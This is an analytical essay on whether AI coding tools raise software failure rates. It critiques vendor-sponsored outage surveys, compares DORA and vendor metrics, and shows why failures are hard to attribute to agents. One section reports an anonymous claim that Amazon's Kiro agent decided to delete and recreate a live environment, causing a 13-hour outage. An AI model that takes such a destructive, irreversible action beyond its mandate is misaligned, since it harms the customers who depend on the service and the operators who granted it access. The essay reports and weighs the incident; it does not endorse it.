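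The 2026 report is about return on investment. Its sample calculation includes a downtime cost of $344,000 and assumes, rather than measures, a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% after a firm adopts AI. The example is still useful for comparing the effects of rate and volume. Out of 1,000 deployments, 5% is 50 failures and 6% is 60. If the firm also doubles its deployments, it has 120 failures. Doubling the volume at the old rate would add 50 failures, while the higher rate at the old volume would add only 10.

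Circei (2026) reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA has cancelled the 2026 survey and annual report that could have updated these findings, in favour of faster, more qualitative research. Circei runs Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and concedes that readers should discount what vendors like him claim. He thinks the decision is defensible but regrets losing a widely trusted benchmark from a group that doesn't sell such software.

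Two other vendors have published figures from 2026. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* draws on records of 22,000 developers' work and reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled, rising by 242.7%. A higher volume of pull requests can't by itself explain this increase, because the figure is a rate per pull request. The median time in review also rose by 441%, which is consistent with reviewers being overloaded.

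DX gives a milder picture, reporting that change failure rates have become more volatile and that AI amplified this volatility but did not create it. It found that many organisations' rates moved by as much as 3 percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Companies also define incidents differently, and a firm that starts logging minor faults will seem to get worse. The company that doubled its pull requests kept a roughly flat revert rate, which would be unlikely if failures per change had tripled everywhere.

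### Who paid for the outage surveys

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reported that 81% of surveyed engineering leaders had seen a production incident or outage linked to their organisation's use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (October 2026) covers the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

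The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. The firm questioned 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies in July and August. A separate survey of more than 200 leaders for CloudBees, covered in Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* (2026), also includes a figure of 81%.

Undo's 81% is the share of leaders who reported at least one incident, so it is weak evidence of how often changes fail. If each company merged 100 AI-assisted changes a week, or 2,600 in six months, and 1 in 1,600 caused an incident, about 80% of the companies would have had at least one. Presumably nearly all of the companies had also had an incident linked to human-written code, but Stokel-Walker's article gives no comparable figure.

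The sample also came from companies with complex codebases and mission-critical software, where faults are likely to be common and serious. "Linked to" could mean that an agent wrote the faulty line, or that an engineer followed a chatbot's bad advice during a repair. The finding that 35% of AI-written code reached production before engineers fully understood it would matter more to the case for review if leaders could judge this accurately across a whole company.

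Other surveys from 2026 had similar results. New Relic (2026), which sells monitoring software, commissioned one from Hanover Research. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, commissioned another from Censuswide. Harness (2026), which sells software for testing and releasing code, published its own.

| Sponsor | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 engineering leaders, US and UK | 81% had an incident linked to AI tools in six months |
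| New Relic | 200 technology decision-makers, US | 78% had more incidents once AI-written code went live |
| Qodo | 500 people, US | 89% had an AI-related incident |
| Harness | 700 engineers and managers, five countries | 69% of the heaviest AI users often had deployment problems with AI-written code |

Every sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey found. That affects which questions sponsors ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

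Tarre's *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (2026) reports that many of New Relic's respondents rated AI-written code above human-written code at review, an answer that doesn't obviously help New Relic's sales pitch. If the code then caused more incidents, reviewers may have been reassured by code that read well and missed faults that a diff wouldn't show. But incidents could also have risen because there was more code.

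Harness's results have the same problem. Of the developers who used AI several times a day, 45% released code at least daily, compared with 15% of weekly users. A team that releases every day can have problems more often than one that releases every month, even if each release is no more likely to fail.

Harness's figures on repair times are harder to explain by volume alone. Teams that used AI several times a day reported an average of 7.6 hours to resolve an incident, compared with 6.3 for weekly users. If this difference is real and AI caused it, *L*, the loss from each failure, would rise along with the number of failures. Engineers might take longer to repair code that nobody on the team wrote, or the heaviest users might work on more complicated systems.

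### Two accounts of the outages at Amazon

Accounts of what caused Amazon's outages conflict. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources at the company, reported that staff using Amazon's AI coding tools had triggered at least two outages in live services. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* describes the claims and the company's reply.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a tool customers use to calculate their costs, according to a newspaper account quoted in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. One of the newspaper's sources said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

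Amazon answered that only one outage had occurred, affecting AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

The two sides disagree about the number of outages, but their explanations of the December one are compatible. If Kiro did delete the environment, the agent made that decision and its overly broad permissions allowed the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but we can't tell from one outage whether a person would have chosen to.

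The Pragmatic Engineer argues that an engineer who lets a tool run unchecked is at fault. That may be the right way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show whether engineers who use agents cause more outages than those who don't.

Amazon said its new safeguards included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production systems. This doesn't require a person to review every AI-written change. The reported deletion resembles the loss of PocketOS's database more than a faulty merge.

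The second dispute concerns an internal meeting that Amazon held in March 2026 to discuss several outages. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* quotes a briefing note seen by the Financial Times. The note's list of contributing factors included the use of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". An Amazon spokesperson told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code or AWS.

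Both of these statements may be accurate too. A contributing factor doesn't have to be present in every incident, and an outage can involve AI without any AI-written code, for example if an engineer acts on a wrong answer from a chatbot. But the briefing note suggests some people inside Amazon thought the problem went beyond one incident. Amazon also has an interest in playing the problem down because it sells AI coding tools.

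Amazon's reply to IT Brew, as published, doesn't mention any new approval rule. The only new rule Amazon confirms in these two statements is the peer review for production access that followed the December outage. Neither statement supports the claim that Amazon's experience led it to require human approval for all AI-written code.

A rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression of a very large company. But TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% didn't trust it to work correctly. SonarSource, which sells a tool for scanning code, sponsored the survey.

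### Why it is hard to attribute failures to agents

Comparing agents' failures with people's requires knowing who wrote each change. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman and colleagues) checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them. In 21.8%, an agent and a person had each made some, and in 6.2%, a person had made all of them. The history of the remaining 4.9% was unclear.

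If a project reverts one of the mixed pull requests, the revert counts against the agent, even if the person wrote the faulty part. The human groups, in turn, can include work by "silent" agents submitted under a developer's name. Both kinds of mislabelling tend to make the two groups look more alike, so a study could miss a real difference.

The cause of an outage is usually harder to identify than the author of a change. Companies publish few post-mortems, mostly about outages customers had already noticed. Outsiders know about Amazon's internal briefing note only because a newspaper reported on it. Even a detailed post-mortem may not record whether an agent wrote the faulty line or whether anyone read it before it merged. Companies that sell AI tools have a reason to omit these details, while companies that sell monitoring or review have a reason to emphasise them.

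Incident reports also rarely include the number of changes that did not fail. Suppose a company traces 60 of its last 100 incidents to agents' changes and the other 40 to people's. If agents wrote 7,500 of its last 10,000 changes, their failure rate was 0.8%, half the 1.6% for people. If agents wrote only 3,000, their rate was 2% and people's was about 0.6%. A company that counts only its failures can't tell these two cases apart.
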